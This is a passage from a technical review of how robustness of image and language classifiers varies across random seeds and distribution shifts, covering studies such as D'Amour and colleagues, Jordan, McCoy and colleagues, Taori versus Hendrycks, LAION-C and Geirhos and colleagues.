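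A correlation too small to detect would also be of little use to the developer. The ResNet-50 copy that does best on pixelated photographs is likely to score about five points above average on them. If the correlation between scores on pixelated and low-contrast photographs were 0.3, that copy would score only about half a point above average on the low-contrast ones.

### Are the differences on natural photographs real?

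On ObjectNet, the usual formula for sampling error gives a value larger than the whole spread in accuracy among the ResNet-50 copies, so it can't show whether some copies are really better than others. D'Amour and colleagues instead used a permutation test, which compares the observed spread with the spread expected if errors fell on the copies at random. The probability of a spread as large as the observed one was 0.002 for ResNet-50 and less than 0.001 for BiT, compared with 0.20 and 0.47 on ordinary ImageNet photographs. So the copies differ on ObjectNet, though not by much in overall accuracy. They differ more in their individual answers, with two ResNet-50 copies disagreeing on about half of the ObjectNet pictures, compared with 16% of the ImageNet ones.

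Ordinary accuracy correlated slightly more strongly with accuracy on ObjectNet than with accuracy on the corruptions. The rank correlation with ObjectNet was 0.22 for ResNet-50 (interval −0.06 to 0.47) and 0.47 for BiT (interval 0.13 to 0.71). The BiT result is hard to interpret because the permutation test showed no sign that the BiT copies really differ in ordinary accuracy.

### A thousand copies

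Jordan trained far more copies, starting with 60,000 copies of a small network on CIFAR-10. Jordan then split the CIFAR-10 test pictures into two halves and checked whether copies that did well on one half also did well on the other. They hardly did, since the top quarter on the first half beat the average of all the copies by only 0.02 points on the second. The copies' measured accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.15 points, but Jordan calculated with a formula that the real standard deviation was 0.033 points.

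Two tests can be uncorrelated for different reasons. Any real difference between copies would show up on both halves of the CIFAR-10 test set, since the halves come from the same source, but there is almost none. The ResNet-50 copies do differ on pixelated and low-contrast photographs, but doing well on one type doesn't predict doing well on the other.

Jordan then trained 1,000 copies of ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, on ImageNet and tested them on five sets of pictures. The estimated real standard deviation in accuracy was 0.034 points on ordinary ImageNet photographs, 0.071 on ImageNetV2, 0.179 on ObjectNet, 0.181 on ImageNet-R and 0.257 on ImageNet-Sketch, which contains sketches of ImageNet's classes. So the copies differ more on the clearly shifted sets, though they are almost equally accurate in distribution.

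These figures also change how to interpret the weak correlation between ordinary accuracy and stress-test performance. The ResNet-18 copies' measured ImageNet accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.118 points, so real differences account for only about 8% of the variance. Even if true ImageNet accuracy correlated at 0.8 with accuracy on some shift, the measured correlation would be at most about 0.23, which D'Amour and colleagues could easily have missed with fifty copies. Whatever the underlying correlation, the differences in ImageNet accuracy are too small to help anyone choose between copies, which is why a stress test looks attractive.

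Among the shifted sets, Jordan found the strongest correlation between ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, with an R² of 0.14 (a correlation of about 0.37). Jordan suggests that these two correlate because both contain many sketch-like pictures. Every other pair had an R² below 0.01, which means a correlation weaker than 0.1 in either direction. With 1,000 copies, even tiny correlations can be statistically significant, and a few of these were.

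Across Jordan's 1,000 copies, accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch and accuracy on ObjectNet had an R² of 0.001. Test noise could make the measured correlation considerably smaller than the true one, because the copies' real differences in accuracy are fractions of a percentage point. But even if the usual formula for the noise were right and accuracy on both sets were near 50%, where noise is greatest, the measured correlation would still be about a third of the true one. With 1,000 copies, this means the true correlation is at most about 0.3. Jordan's result is therefore better evidence that some shifts have little in common than the result from the fifty ResNet-50 copies, although Jordan did not test the ImageNet-C corruptions.

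A theory by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, cited by Jordan, may explain the extra variation under shift. They studied logistic regression, a simple classifier, and found that the random starting weights affect its behaviour more on inputs unlike any in the training data than on familiar ones. Training corrects the weights that matter for familiar inputs but may leave others near their starting values. If seeds scatter those other weights in many directions, the round-cloud model in the previous section implies that results on two shifts are correlated only when the shifts push inputs in similar directions, as two collections of sketches might.

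### One hundred copies of a language model

For text, D'Amour and colleagues used BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT first learns to predict missing words in a large body of text (pretraining), then learns a particular task (fine-tuning). Both stages involve chance. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained the large version of BERT five times with different seeds and fine-tuned each result on MNLI twenty times, producing 100 classifiers.

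MNLI has two ordinary test sets, a "matched" one drawn from the same genres as the training data and a "mismatched" one drawn from other genres. All 100 classifiers scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on the matched set and between 83.8% and 84.7% on the mismatched set. The stress tests were HANS and a collection from *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* (Naik, Ravichander and colleagues, 2018). Several tests in that collection add text that does not affect the right answer. One appends "and true is true" to the second sentence of a pair, and another appends "and false is not true", which may mislead a classifier that treats "not" as a sign of contradiction. Other tests in the collection introduce spelling mistakes, swap a word for its opposite or require simple reasoning about numbers.

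The classifiers' accuracy varied much more on most of these tests than on MNLI, and MNLI accuracy was a poor predictor of which classifiers would do well. The rank correlation between MNLI accuracy and test accuracy was 0.07 for HANS and about 0.4 for the spelling tests, which were the easiest to predict. Misspelled MNLI pairs still look much like ordinary ones, whereas HANS pairs come from templates designed to make a shortcut fail.

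The 100 classifiers' results on different stress tests also correlated only weakly with one another, except for pairs of tests that appear to probe the same bias. Some of these pairs are easy to recognize in the collection by Naik and colleagues, because most of the alterations come in a matched and a mismatched version, which apply the same change to different sentences. A classifier misled by an irrelevant "not" should do badly on both versions of the negation test, but it need not have particular trouble with misspelled words.

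This exception also helps show whether noise explains the low correlations. If differences in score were mostly due to chance, two versions of the same test would also correlate weakly. Where they correlate strongly, both must measure stable differences between classifiers, so a low correlation with a different test is harder to attribute to noise.

Each group of twenty classifiers shares a pretraining run, however, so the 100 classifiers are not independent. The choice of pretraining run had a detectable effect on every stress test. D'Amour and colleagues' figures imply that the pretraining seed accounts for about a sixth of the variance on HANS and about half on the matched spelling test. For estimating the correlation between those two tests, the 100 classifiers are about as informative as 40 independent ones. Five pretraining runs are also too few to show whether a run that helps on one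 test generally helps on another.

### When a better score on one test goes with a worse score on another

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) looked more closely at HANS in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. They fine-tuned the smaller base version of BERT on MNLI 100 times, always from the same pretrained network. The copies' MNLI scores ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%, and on average two copies gave the same answer on 93% of the MNLI pairs.

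HANS tests for three related shortcuts. The first is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words (lexical overlap). The second is to assume that it implies any unbroken run of its words, so that "The doctor near the actor danced" would imply that the actor danced. The third is to assume that it implies any complete grammatical unit within it, such as a clause, so that "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would imply that the artist slept. The table shows accuracy on pairs where the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

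| Shortcut | Lowest copy | Highest copy | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap, all pairs | 5% | 55% | 28% | 12 |
| Lexical overlap, subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% | 17 |
| Lexical overlap, passive sentences | 0% | 4% | 1% | 1 |
| Unbroken run of words | 1% | 14% | 5% | 2 |
| Grammatical unit | 3% | 24% | 13% | 4 |

Sampling error is too small to explain the spread across runs on lexical overlap. That category has 5,000 pairs, so the sampling error is about 0.6 points, while the standard deviation across runs is 12.

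A classifier can improve on one kind of sentence pair without improving on a similar kind. Some copies often judged correctly that "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". But no copy scored above 4% on passive pairs such as "The senators were helped by the managers" and "The senators helped the managers", even though both kinds of pair test the lexical-overlap shortcut and require the classifier to work out who did what to whom.

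*Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) tests whether the same 100 copies fall into distinct groups. It blends the weights of two copies in different proportions, such as 90% of one and 10% of the other, and measures each blend's error on ordinary MNLI pairs. The two copies are versions of the same solution if the error stays low at every proportion, and different solutions if it rises in between.

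By this measure, 12 of the copies formed a separate group. They averaged 9.6% on the lexical-overlap pairs, while the other 88 averaged 30.1%. Ordinary MNLI accuracy differed by only half a point, at 83.9% and 84.4%. Juneja and colleagues found the groups without using HANS, so the grouping doesn't just restate the HANS scores. The averages and the spread within each group imply that group membership accounts for only about 30% of the variance on lexical overlap, and that most of the rest is among the 88.

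The small group did worse on lexical overlap, but copies that did well on the grammatical-unit pairs tended to belong to it. Copies with higher accuracy on MNLI and most of the other diagnostic sets tended to have lower accuracy on these pairs. Juneja and colleagues suggest that a classifier can use the grammatical-unit shortcut only if it recognizes grammatical units. A copy that treats a sentence as an unordered collection of words would therefore avoid the shortcut because it has not learned enough grammar to use it.

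The reversal is more striking because all the pairs in the table have the answer "not implied", so a copy that gives that answer more readily does better on all three HANS categories. As expected, Juneja and colleagues found that copies that did better on the pairs that contradict a shortcut did worse on those that agree with it. A developer who chose the copy with the best score on the grammatical-unit pairs would still tend to get one that relies more on lexical overlap.

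The grouping depends on the model and the training method. Juneja and colleagues found no clear groups among copies of RoBERTa, which has BERT's architecture but longer pretraining. The RoBERTa copies also did better on lexical overlap. BERT's groups largely disappeared too when training began with only the final layer and then continued with the whole network. In judging whether sentences were grammatical, only one of 48 copies stood apart, and it outperformed the rest on sentences from unfamiliar sources.

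Differences inside the networks are not a general guide to robustness either. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) measured how differently two copies represent the same ordinary inputs. Among the 100 copies from McCoy and colleagues, the more a copy differed internally from the one that did best on lexical overlap, the further it tended to fall behind in accuracy on that test, with rank correlations of about 0.5. For 100 smaller BERT classifiers with varying pretraining and fine-tuning seeds, the correlations were about 0.2 on the antonym test and about 0.1 or less on the numerical one. For 100 image networks tested on corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures, they were about 0.05. The experiments use different models, so they don't compare the shifts directly, but they give no sign of a single internal difference that makes a copy robust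 in general.

### What newer studies add

Recent work with newer language models has mostly measured how much results vary between seeds, not whether a seed that helps under one shift helps under another. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025) added 45 pretraining runs to five existing ones, covering ten seeds at each of five model sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Training followed a very similar course across seeds, apart from some outlier runs. This overall stability is compatible with the earlier results, since the BERT copies also looked alike until they were tested on HANS.

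*Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) compared five fine-tuning seeds on two standard collections of language tasks. Accuracy varied substantially on several tasks, and no seed was consistently best. This is limited evidence about robustness because fine-tuning produces a separate classifier for each task, so a seed that works well on two tasks has produced two different classifiers. Some of the variation is probably also due to chance. On COPA, a test of reasoning about causes and effects, accuracy had a standard deviation of 3.6 points across seeds, but the public validation set has only 100 questions, for which the usual formula gives a sampling error of about four points.

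In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), fine-tuning with different seeds produced about twice as much variance as the sampling error researchers usually report. The study used one fixed benchmark, so some of that variance may come from the unrelated errors on individual questions that Jordan describes.

Seed variation also matters when researchers compare training methods. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra, 2025) simulated comparisons of medical-image models whose scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of one point. An observed advantage of about one point was likely to be unreliable no matter how large the test set was, because adding test images does not reduce variation between training runs. The problem can be much worse under a distribution shift. D'Amour and colleagues found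 a standard deviation of 2.4 points on pixelated photographs, which implies that two ResNet-50 copies trained by the same method differ by more than 6.7 points about one time in twenty. A researcher who trains one network with each of two methods could easily mistake a gap of several points for an effect of the method.

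## From edited images to natural photographs

Comparing copies of a model that differ only in random seed can't show whether a training method that helps under one shift also helps under another. Around 2020, two groups of researchers disagreed about whether models that do better on edited images also do better on unedited photographs unlike the training data. This mattered because edited images take almost no work to make, since the original labels still apply, whereas people have to find and label every picture in a new collection. If edited images were a good substitute, developers could skip most of that work.

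Taori and colleagues concluded that models robust to edited images are mostly not robust to distribution shifts in natural photographs. They put an early version of their paper online in late 2019. Hendrycks and colleagues disputed the conclusion in a 2020 paper that appeared at a conference in 2021. Taori and colleagues responded in an appendix to the full version of their paper, also from 2020.

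### 204 models and seven natural shifts

Taori and colleagues sorted their ImageNet models into three groups. The 78 standard models were trained only on ImageNet, without any technique meant to make them robust. Another 86 used a robustness technique, such as a modified architecture or data augmentation (altering the training images, for example by adding noise). The last 30 were trained on much more data than ImageNet contains. These counts add up to 194, but the paper's appendix lists all 204 models. With 213 test conditions, the study produced about a billion predictions.

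Seven of the tests were natural shifts:

- Four are new collections of pictures. Two of these are ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet, and the other two consist of single frames from videos, 1,109 from a collection called ImageNet-Vid and 2,530 from YouTube.
- Two use the same videos but also include up to 20 neighbouring frames that look almost the same to a person. A model gets credit only if it is right on all of them.
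- The last is ImageNet-A, a set of web pictures that a ResNet-50 had misclassified.

Most of the synthetic tests were corruptions such as noise, blur and fog. Others were adversarial attacks, which search for a change to the picture that makes the model give a wrong answer. The change is usually too small for a person to notice.

For each shift, the researchers fitted the baseline to the standard models and calculated every other model's effective robustness, meaning its accuracy under the shift beyond what its ordinary accuracy predicts. Across these other models, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of 0.24 with effective robustness to corruptions and −0.05 with effective robustness to attacks. Robustness to corruptions therefore accounts for about 6% of the variation in effective robustness on ImageNetV2, and robustness to attacks accounts for almost none.

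These correlations may be low because effective robustness on ImageNetV2 hardly varies. Its standard deviation is about 0.7 points among the non-standard models in the paper's list of individual models. The usual formula gives a sampling error of about 0.5 points for 10,000 pictures, which would account for half the variance. But correcting for that much noise would raise the correlation only from 0.24 to about 0.34, and the formula probably overstates the noise.

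A large gain on corrupted images can come with little gain on ImageNetV2. A standard ResNet-50 correctly classifies 76.1% of ordinary photographs and 41.6% of corrupted ones. A ResNet-50 trained with two kinds of augmentation, DeepAugment and AugMix, correctly classifies 75.8% and 58.3%. Its accuracy on corrupted images is almost 17 points higher, but its effective robustness on the new photographs in ImageNetV2 is only 0.7 points higher (−0.1 against −0.8).

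### Some corruptions predict better than others

A few corruptions could predict natural robustness well even if the average over many does not, so Taori and colleagues also correlated each synthetic test with each natural one. The table shows some of these correlations. The figures for single corruptions use the public ImageNet-C files, and the averages for ImageNetV2 differ by 0.01 from those above, which were calculated separately.

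| Natural shift | All corruptions | All attacks | Brightness | Gaussian blur | Gaussian noise | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.25 | −0.04 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| ObjectNet | 0.06 | −0.19 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.31 |
| Single frames, ImageNet-Vid | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| Single frames, YouTube | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.34 | −0.03 |
| Neighbouring frames, ImageNet-Vid | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.71 | −0.64 |
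| Neighbouring frames, YouTube | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.62 | −0.60 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.02 | −0.12 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.04 |

No synthetic test in the table correlates strongly with all seven natural shifts, though some correlations for particular pairs are substantial. Brightness and blur are the best of these predictors for ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet, but poor ones for consistency between video frames. Noise and attacks show the reverse pattern.

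Even the better correlations can depend on how the images were produced. When the researchers brightened the images with their own program, the correlation with ImageNetV2 was 0.34, compared with 0.56 for the public files, and the correlation with ObjectNet was 0.11, compared with 0.48. Their program kept the brightened images in memory, whereas the public files have gone through JPEG compression. Most of the apparent link between brightness and ObjectNet must therefore have come from the compression or from some small difference between the two programs.

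Training on a corruption that predicts well does not necessarily help either. A ResNet-50 trained on brightened images had an effective robustness of −0.3 points on ImageNetV2, and so did one trained on images with altered colour saturation. The second network lost only 1 point of accuracy when saturation was altered, compared with 12 for an ordinary network. But it lost 18 points between neighbouring video frames, almost as many as the ordinary network's 19.

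Gu and colleagues had earlier found correlations near 0.95 between robustness on video and accuracy under colour changes such as brightness and hue. Taori and colleagues found correlations of only 0.1 to 0.5 for such changes. They suggest that the earlier figure mostly reflected ordinary accuracy, since better models do better on both tests and Gu and colleagues had only partly corrected for this. The video frames also differed, because people had checked the newer sets and removed frames where the object was missing, mislabelled or very blurred.

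ImageNet-A is a special case because of how its makers selected the pictures. Models less accurate than a ResNet-50 score close to chance on it, and above that level each extra percentage point of accuracy on ImageNet comes with at least eight more on ImageNet-A. Taori and colleagues therefore fitted separate lines below and above ResNet-50's accuracy. After this correction, they saw no relation between effective robustness on ImageNet-A and either kind of synthetic robustness.

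### Adversarial training and video

The highest correlation in the table, 0.84, is between robustness to attacks and robustness to neighbouring frames in ImageNet-Vid. The models it was measured on had been adversarially trained, meaning that a program attacks the training images and the model learns to classify them correctly anyway. This teaches a model to keep its answer when a picture changes slightly, which the neighbouring frames test with unedited pictures. Both tests also measure the worst case, since an attack searches for the most damaging change and the video test counts a model as wrong if it misclassifies a single frame.

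The adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on the ImageNet-Vid sequences and 4.9 on the YouTube ones. But effective robustness here is measured relative to accuracy on single frames, which adversarial training lowers. One adversarially trained ResNet-50 correctly classifies only 62.4% of ordinary ImageNet photographs, nearly 14 points less than the standard version.

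To check whether a method is worth using, Taori and colleagues also calculated relative robustness, which is a model's accuracy on the shifted data minus that of the same network trained without the method. For adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks, this averaged −8.5 points on the ImageNet-Vid sequences and −0.7 on the YouTube ones. The ordinary network would usually have given more correct answers on video, even though its answers change more often from frame to frame.

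Adversarial training may also explain the negative correlations between fog and neighbouring frames. Taori and colleagues found that adversarially trained models do worse than others on edits that reduce contrast across the whole picture, such as fog. These models would then rank near the top on neighbouring frames but near the bottom on fog.

Training on larger and more varied data was the only intervention across these tests that raised effective robustness on several natural shifts, and it did not work for every model.

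### The reply

Hendrycks and colleagues thought that the existing natural test sets were too few, and too hard to interpret because several things change in them at once. They built four new ones. This report has already described two of them, ImageNet-R (paintings, toys and other renditions) and StreetView StoreFronts (shop fronts). Real Blurry Images contains 1,000 photographs from Flickr, which they found by searching for an object's name and the word "blurry". DeepFashion Remixed contains pictures of clothing, and each of its eight shifted test sets changes one thing, such as how large the garment appears or how much of it is hidden.

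They also introduced DeepAugment, which passes each training picture through a network that normally compresses or sharpens images. Random changes to that network's weights and internal signals, such as setting some to zero or reversing their sign, distort the picture but leave the object recognizable. AugMix, an older method, combines simple edits such as shifting the picture or reducing the number of colours. Neither method uses the corruptions in ImageNet-C.

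The table shows error rates, the percentage of wrong answers. "Self-attention" refers to added components that help a network relate distant parts of a picture. "Artificial blur" is the average over four kinds of blur in ImageNet-C. The networks in the last column learned from images of North American shop fronts instead of ImageNet. A dash means the researchers did not report a result.

| Network | ImageNet, same 200 classes as ImageNet-R | ImageNet-R | Artificial blur | Real blur | Shop fronts in France |
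|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 7.9 | 63.9 | 65 | 58.7 | 56.7 |
| + pretraining on ten times more data | 7.0 | 62.8 | 59 | 54.8 | – |
| + self-attention | 7.0 | 63.2 | 62 | 56.5 | – |
| + adversarial training | 25.1 | 68.6 | 74 | 71.6 | – |
| + speckle noise | 8.1 | 62.1 | 62 | 56.9 | 57.4 |
| + style transfer (repainting in artistic styles) | 8.9 | 58.5 | 61 | 56.7 | 59.3 |
| + AugMix | 7.1 | 58.9 | 54 | 54.4 | 55.4 |
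| + DeepAugment | 7.5 | 57.8 | 55 | 54.2 | 59.1 |
| + DeepAugment and AugMix | 8.0 | 53.2 | 45 | 51.7 | – |
| ResNet-152, a larger network | 6.8 | 58.7 | 58 | 54.3 | – |

Training with DeepAugment and AugMix together cut the error rate on ImageNet-R from 63.9% to 53.2%. The error rate on ordinary photographs of the same objects stayed at about 8%, so better accuracy on those can't explain the gain. Because ImageNet-R consists of unedited pictures, this is a clear case of training on edited images improving accuracy under a natural shift.

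### From artificial blur to real blur

The blur results are the most direct evidence on whether an artificial test can stand in for a natural one. Every method in the table except adversarial training lowered the error rate on both artificial and real blur. The correlation between the two error rates is 0.87 across all ten networks. It rises to 0.94 without the adversarially trained network, which is far worse than the rest on both. For the remaining nine networks, the partial correlation controlling for ordinary ImageNet accuracy is about 0.97.

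There are only nine networks, and most are variants of the same ResNet-50. With 1,000 photographs, each error rate also has a sampling error of about 1.6 points, which is larger than many of the differences between methods. But if the nine networks were independent, a correlation of 0.94 would have a 95% interval from about 0.7 to nearly 1, so a weak link is unlikely.

The size of the gain transfers less reliably than the ranking. Combining DeepAugment and AugMix lowered the error rate by 20 points on artificial blur but by only 7 on real blur. A developer could reasonably use artificial blur to choose between these methods, but would badly overestimate the improvement on real photographs by expecting the same gain.

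### Shop fronts and clothing

The shop-front networks had to recognize 20 types of business, such as bakeries, banks and pharmacies. Error rates hardly changed when the pictures came from an older camera or an earlier year. The ordinary ResNet-50 had an error rate of 27.2% on pictures like the training data and 28.6% on pictures from the older camera, but 56.7% on pictures from France.

None of the methods closed this gap. For all five networks, the error rate was 28.6 to 29.5 points higher in France than at home. AugMix had the lowest error rate in both places, while DeepAugment, the best single method on ImageNet-R, raised the error rate in both. The researchers tested only data augmentation because they could keep each version of the data for no more than 30 days, so larger networks or more pretraining might have helped. They note that French shop fronts differ visibly in architecture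 and design, but they found no consistent sign of the camera or the year in the pictures.

DeepFashion Remixed gave a similar result. Its score is mean average precision, a measure for pictures that can have several correct labels, where higher is better. The ordinary ResNet-50 scored 77.6 on pictures like the training data and 55.1 on average over the eight shifts. The best network, which had more pretraining, scored 80.8 and 58.3, so both networks had a gap of 22.5 points. The gap was between 22 and 23.5 points for all nine networks.

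Even an augmentation designed for one of the shifts did little. Random Erasure imitates a partly hidden garment by deleting rectangles from the training pictures, but it raised the score on heavily hidden garments only from 41.2 to 42.6. Style transfer, which doesn't hide any of the garment, raised that score to 43.2 but lowered the score on garments that appear small from 39.4 to 37.6.

Hendrycks and colleagues summarized their results in a table of hypotheses that certain kinds of methods improve robustness. For each test, a plus means that the evidence supports the hypothesis, a minus means that there is no supporting evidence or that the evidence is against it, and a blank means that they did not test it.

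| Method | ImageNet-C | Real Blurry Images | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | DeepFashion Remixed | StreetView StoreFronts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger models | + | + | + | + | − | |
| Self-attention | + | + | + | − | − | |
| Diverse data augmentation | + | + | − | + | − | − |
| Pretraining | + | + | + | − | − | |

They call the table highly simplified, and a single sign does leave out a lot. For example, pretraining gets a minus for ImageNet-R, even though a network pretrained on a billion Instagram pictures did far better than the rest. Instagram helped because it contains many renditions of the kind that ImageNet excludes.

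The first two columns are the same, which fits the blur results. No other two columns are the same, leaving aside StreetView StoreFronts, where the researchers tested only one kind of method. All four kinds of method helped on both ImageNet-C and real blur, but only two helped on ImageNet-R and none helped on DeepFashion Remixed. The table therefore supports a narrower conclusion than that of Hendrycks and colleagues, who describe the gains on ImageNet-R and real blur as "a resounding validation of using synthetic benchmarks to measure model robustness".

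### Why both results can be right

The two papers contradict each other less than their summaries suggest. Hendrycks and colleagues set out to refute the claim that measures against synthetic shifts cannot help with natural ones, and ImageNet-R provides the one good counterexample they need. In the full version of their paper, Taori and colleagues claim only that robustness "often" fails to transfer, which is compatible with that counterexample.

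Taori and colleagues then added ImageNet-R and the DeepAugment networks to their own collection. The ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix had an effective robustness of 10.2 points on ImageNet-R, but about zero on ImageNetV2, and it showed no benefit on ObjectNet. Since the same network was robust under one natural shift and not under the others, different networks or ways of measuring do not explain the disagreement.

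Across all the non-standard models, effective robustness on ImageNet-R had a correlation of 0.35 with robustness to corruptions and 0.30 with robustness to attacks. Taori and colleagues describe both correlations as weak. But the correlation with corruptions rose to 0.76 when they looked only at models with a robustness intervention other than adversarial training. Most of these models use data augmentation or a modified architecture, the kind for which Hendrycks and colleagues had reported transfer.

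The other models probably lower the overall figure because they can do well on ImageNet-R for different reasons. Some of those trained on extra data had an effective robustness of up to 29.1 points on it, while others had none. The more robust ones may just have seen more drawings and paintings in training. Adversarial training made the ResNet-50 that Hendrycks and colleagues tested worse on ImageNet-R, but a larger adversarially trained network with added denoising layers had an effective robustness of 22.7 points and was 5.7 points more accurate on ImageNet-R than the same network without either.

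The most plausible explanation for the differing findings is that robustness transfers when the natural shift changes the same image properties as the edit. Accidental blur and blur added by a program both remove fine detail. A cartoon or embroidery of a dog keeps the dog's outline but replaces the texture of its fur. DeepAugment and style transfer also distort textures, so a network trained with them has to rely more on shape. A photograph of a French bakery has ordinary textures, but the bakery's design differs from that of a North American one, and blurring, adding noise to or repainting a photograph doesn't reproduce that difference.

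ImageNetV2 also fits this account, because its makers tried to change nothing. Hendrycks and colleagues cite work by Engstrom and colleagues, who traced most of the accuracy drop on ImageNetV2 to a statistical bias in how its pictures were selected. After correcting for this bias, they estimated a drop of 3.6%, down from the 11–14% originally reported. If most of the drop comes from which pictures were chosen rather than how they look, training on damaged images would do little to reduce it. The round-cloud model from earlier also implies that effective robustness carries over only between shifts in similar directions.

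One weakness of this account is that people have mostly applied it after seeing the results. Neither paper measured how similar two shifts are and then predicted how well robustness would transfer. The resemblance between artificial and real blur is easy to see afterwards, but it is harder to explain why robustness to corruptions had a correlation of 0.5 to 0.6 with effective robustness on single video frames. Compression might be the reason, since online video is usually heavily compressed and a ResNet-50 trained on JPEG-compressed images gained 6.3 points of accuracy on the YouTube frames. But one trained on black-and-white images also gained 1.8 points there, even though it was 13 points less accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs, and Taori and colleagues leave the reason open.

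### Choosing a better set of edits

If transfer depends on shared properties, a test with more varied edits should predict natural shifts better, because it is more likely to share properties with them. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, tested this idea. They sorted 40 corruptions into six categories, including blurs, lighting changes, colour distortions and spatial changes such as rotation. They then assembled thousands of random sets of corruptions and used 21 models to check how well the accuracy loss on each set matched the loss on five natural test sets.

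Sets of corruptions drawn unevenly from the six categories correlated less strongly with the natural tests than balanced sets of the same size. Sets of six corruptions had an average correlation of 0.67 when they came from only two categories and 0.72 when they included one from each category. With three from each category, the average was 0.75. ImageNet-C had a correlation of 0.70.

These correlations are much higher than those of Taori and colleagues, particularly for ImageNet-C and ImageNetV2, where Laugros and colleagues found 0.86. This is probably mainly because Laugros and colleagues measured the raw loss of accuracy instead of effective robustness. Their models' accuracy on ordinary photographs ranges from about 70% for a ResNet-18 to about 84% for a network pretrained on Instagram pictures, though they considered these accuracies comparable. As the probit line showed, models that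 are more accurate in distribution usually lose less under a shift, so the losses on two shifts would be correlated even if robustness did not transfer at all. Consistent with this explanation, ImageNet-C had its highest correlation with ImageNetV2, the natural test that follows ordinary accuracy most closely.

Comparing sets of corruptions is more informative than looking at the correlations themselves, because ordinary accuracy affects all the sets in a similar way. The comparison suggests that using more varied corruptions helps a little, but not on every shift. Compared with ImageNet-C, the most varied sets raised the correlation from 0.57 to 0.71 on ImageNet-R but lowered it from 0.86 to 0.79 on ImageNetV2.

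### LAION-C and models trained on web images

The networks in this dispute date from 2020 or earlier, and most were trained only on ImageNet, where blurred or noisy pictures are unusual. Many later models were trained on hundreds of millions of web images. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue that for such models the corruptions in ImageNet-C are no longer a distribution shift. They searched LAION, a large public collection of web images used for training, and easily found pictures with the same kinds of noise, blur, weather and compression. A high score on ImageNet-C may therefore show only that a model has seen such corruptions before.

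Their replacement, LAION-C, applies six edits that are unlikely to occur on the web. One rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of other small photographs, and another covers it with hundreds of geometric shapes. The other four shift and recolour parts of the picture, break it into short vertical lines, scatter patches of other photographs over it, or alternately brighten and darken the squares of a grid. The test has 131,040 images in 16 broad classes such as bird, boat and chair. On a standard measure of the distance between image collections, LAION-C is about 70 from LAION, and ImageNet-C is about 40.

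Among 40 models that classified at least 60% of ImageNet-C images correctly, the Kendall rank correlation between ImageNet-C and LAION-C results was 0.66. In about 83% of pairs, the model that did better on ImageNet-C also did better on LAION-C. Part of this agreement probably comes from some models being better overall, because the correlation isn't adjusted for ordinary accuracy. For the same reason, it can't be compared directly with the 0.24 that Taori and colleagues found.

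Models with nearly equal overall accuracy can still differ substantially on particular kinds of distortion. Two of the best models in the study, both from the EVA family, correctly classify 89.8% and 90.1% of ordinary ImageNet photographs and average 67.5% and 66.8% on LAION-C. But the first is ahead by 13 points on pictures covered with patches of other photographs, and the second by 7 points on shifted and recoloured ones. Noise is unlikely to explain these differences, because Li and colleagues made the test large enough for a 3-point difference between models to be statistically significant.

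They also showed how strongly familiarity affects such scores by fine-tuning a large network on ImageNet training pictures with the six edits. Its accuracy rose from 45% to 81% on mosaics and from 51% to 94% on vertical lines, while its accuracy on unedited pictures fell from 99.8% to 99.2%. A model whose training data happened to include similar pictures would look much more robust than one trained without them, so they advise against training on LAION-C.

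LAION-C is a better test of how models handle unfamiliar edits, but it does not show whether that ability carries over to natural photographs. There is some reason to doubt that it does. Some models beat the human participants on the pictures with the most patches, where more than 90% of the object is hidden, and Li and colleagues suspect that these models used what was left of the background. Relying on the background could hurt them on a test like ObjectNet, where it is random. The newest models in the study, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, date from 2024, so the results also provide little evidence of how current models would do.

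## From one image corruption or attack to another

Similarity between shifts is easier to test when researchers create the shifts themselves, because they know exactly how each one changes an image. They can train a network on one shift, test it on another and look in the images for the reason for the result.

### Two kinds of noise that look alike

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, trained separate copies of a ResNet-50 on different distortions of ImageNet photographs from 16 broad categories, such as dog, car and chair. Two of the distortions were uniform noise, which adds a random amount to every pixel, and salt-and-pepper noise, which turns some pixels black or white. Both make a picture look grainy to a person.

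The networks beat human observers on the distortions they had trained on. But the network trained on salt-and-pepper noise did no better than chance (about 6% accuracy with 16 categories) on uniform noise. The network trained on uniform noise was also close to chance on salt-and-pepper noise. *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017), a preliminary version of the study, had found no transfer from uniform to salt-and-pepper noise in networks only fine-tuned on noise.

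Training on a wider variety of distortions did not solve the problem. Geirhos and colleagues trained two networks, each on all the distortions except one of the two types of noise. Each network did well on the eight distortions it had seen, including the other type of noise, but got only 11–14% on the one left out. A network trained on that noise got more than 70%.

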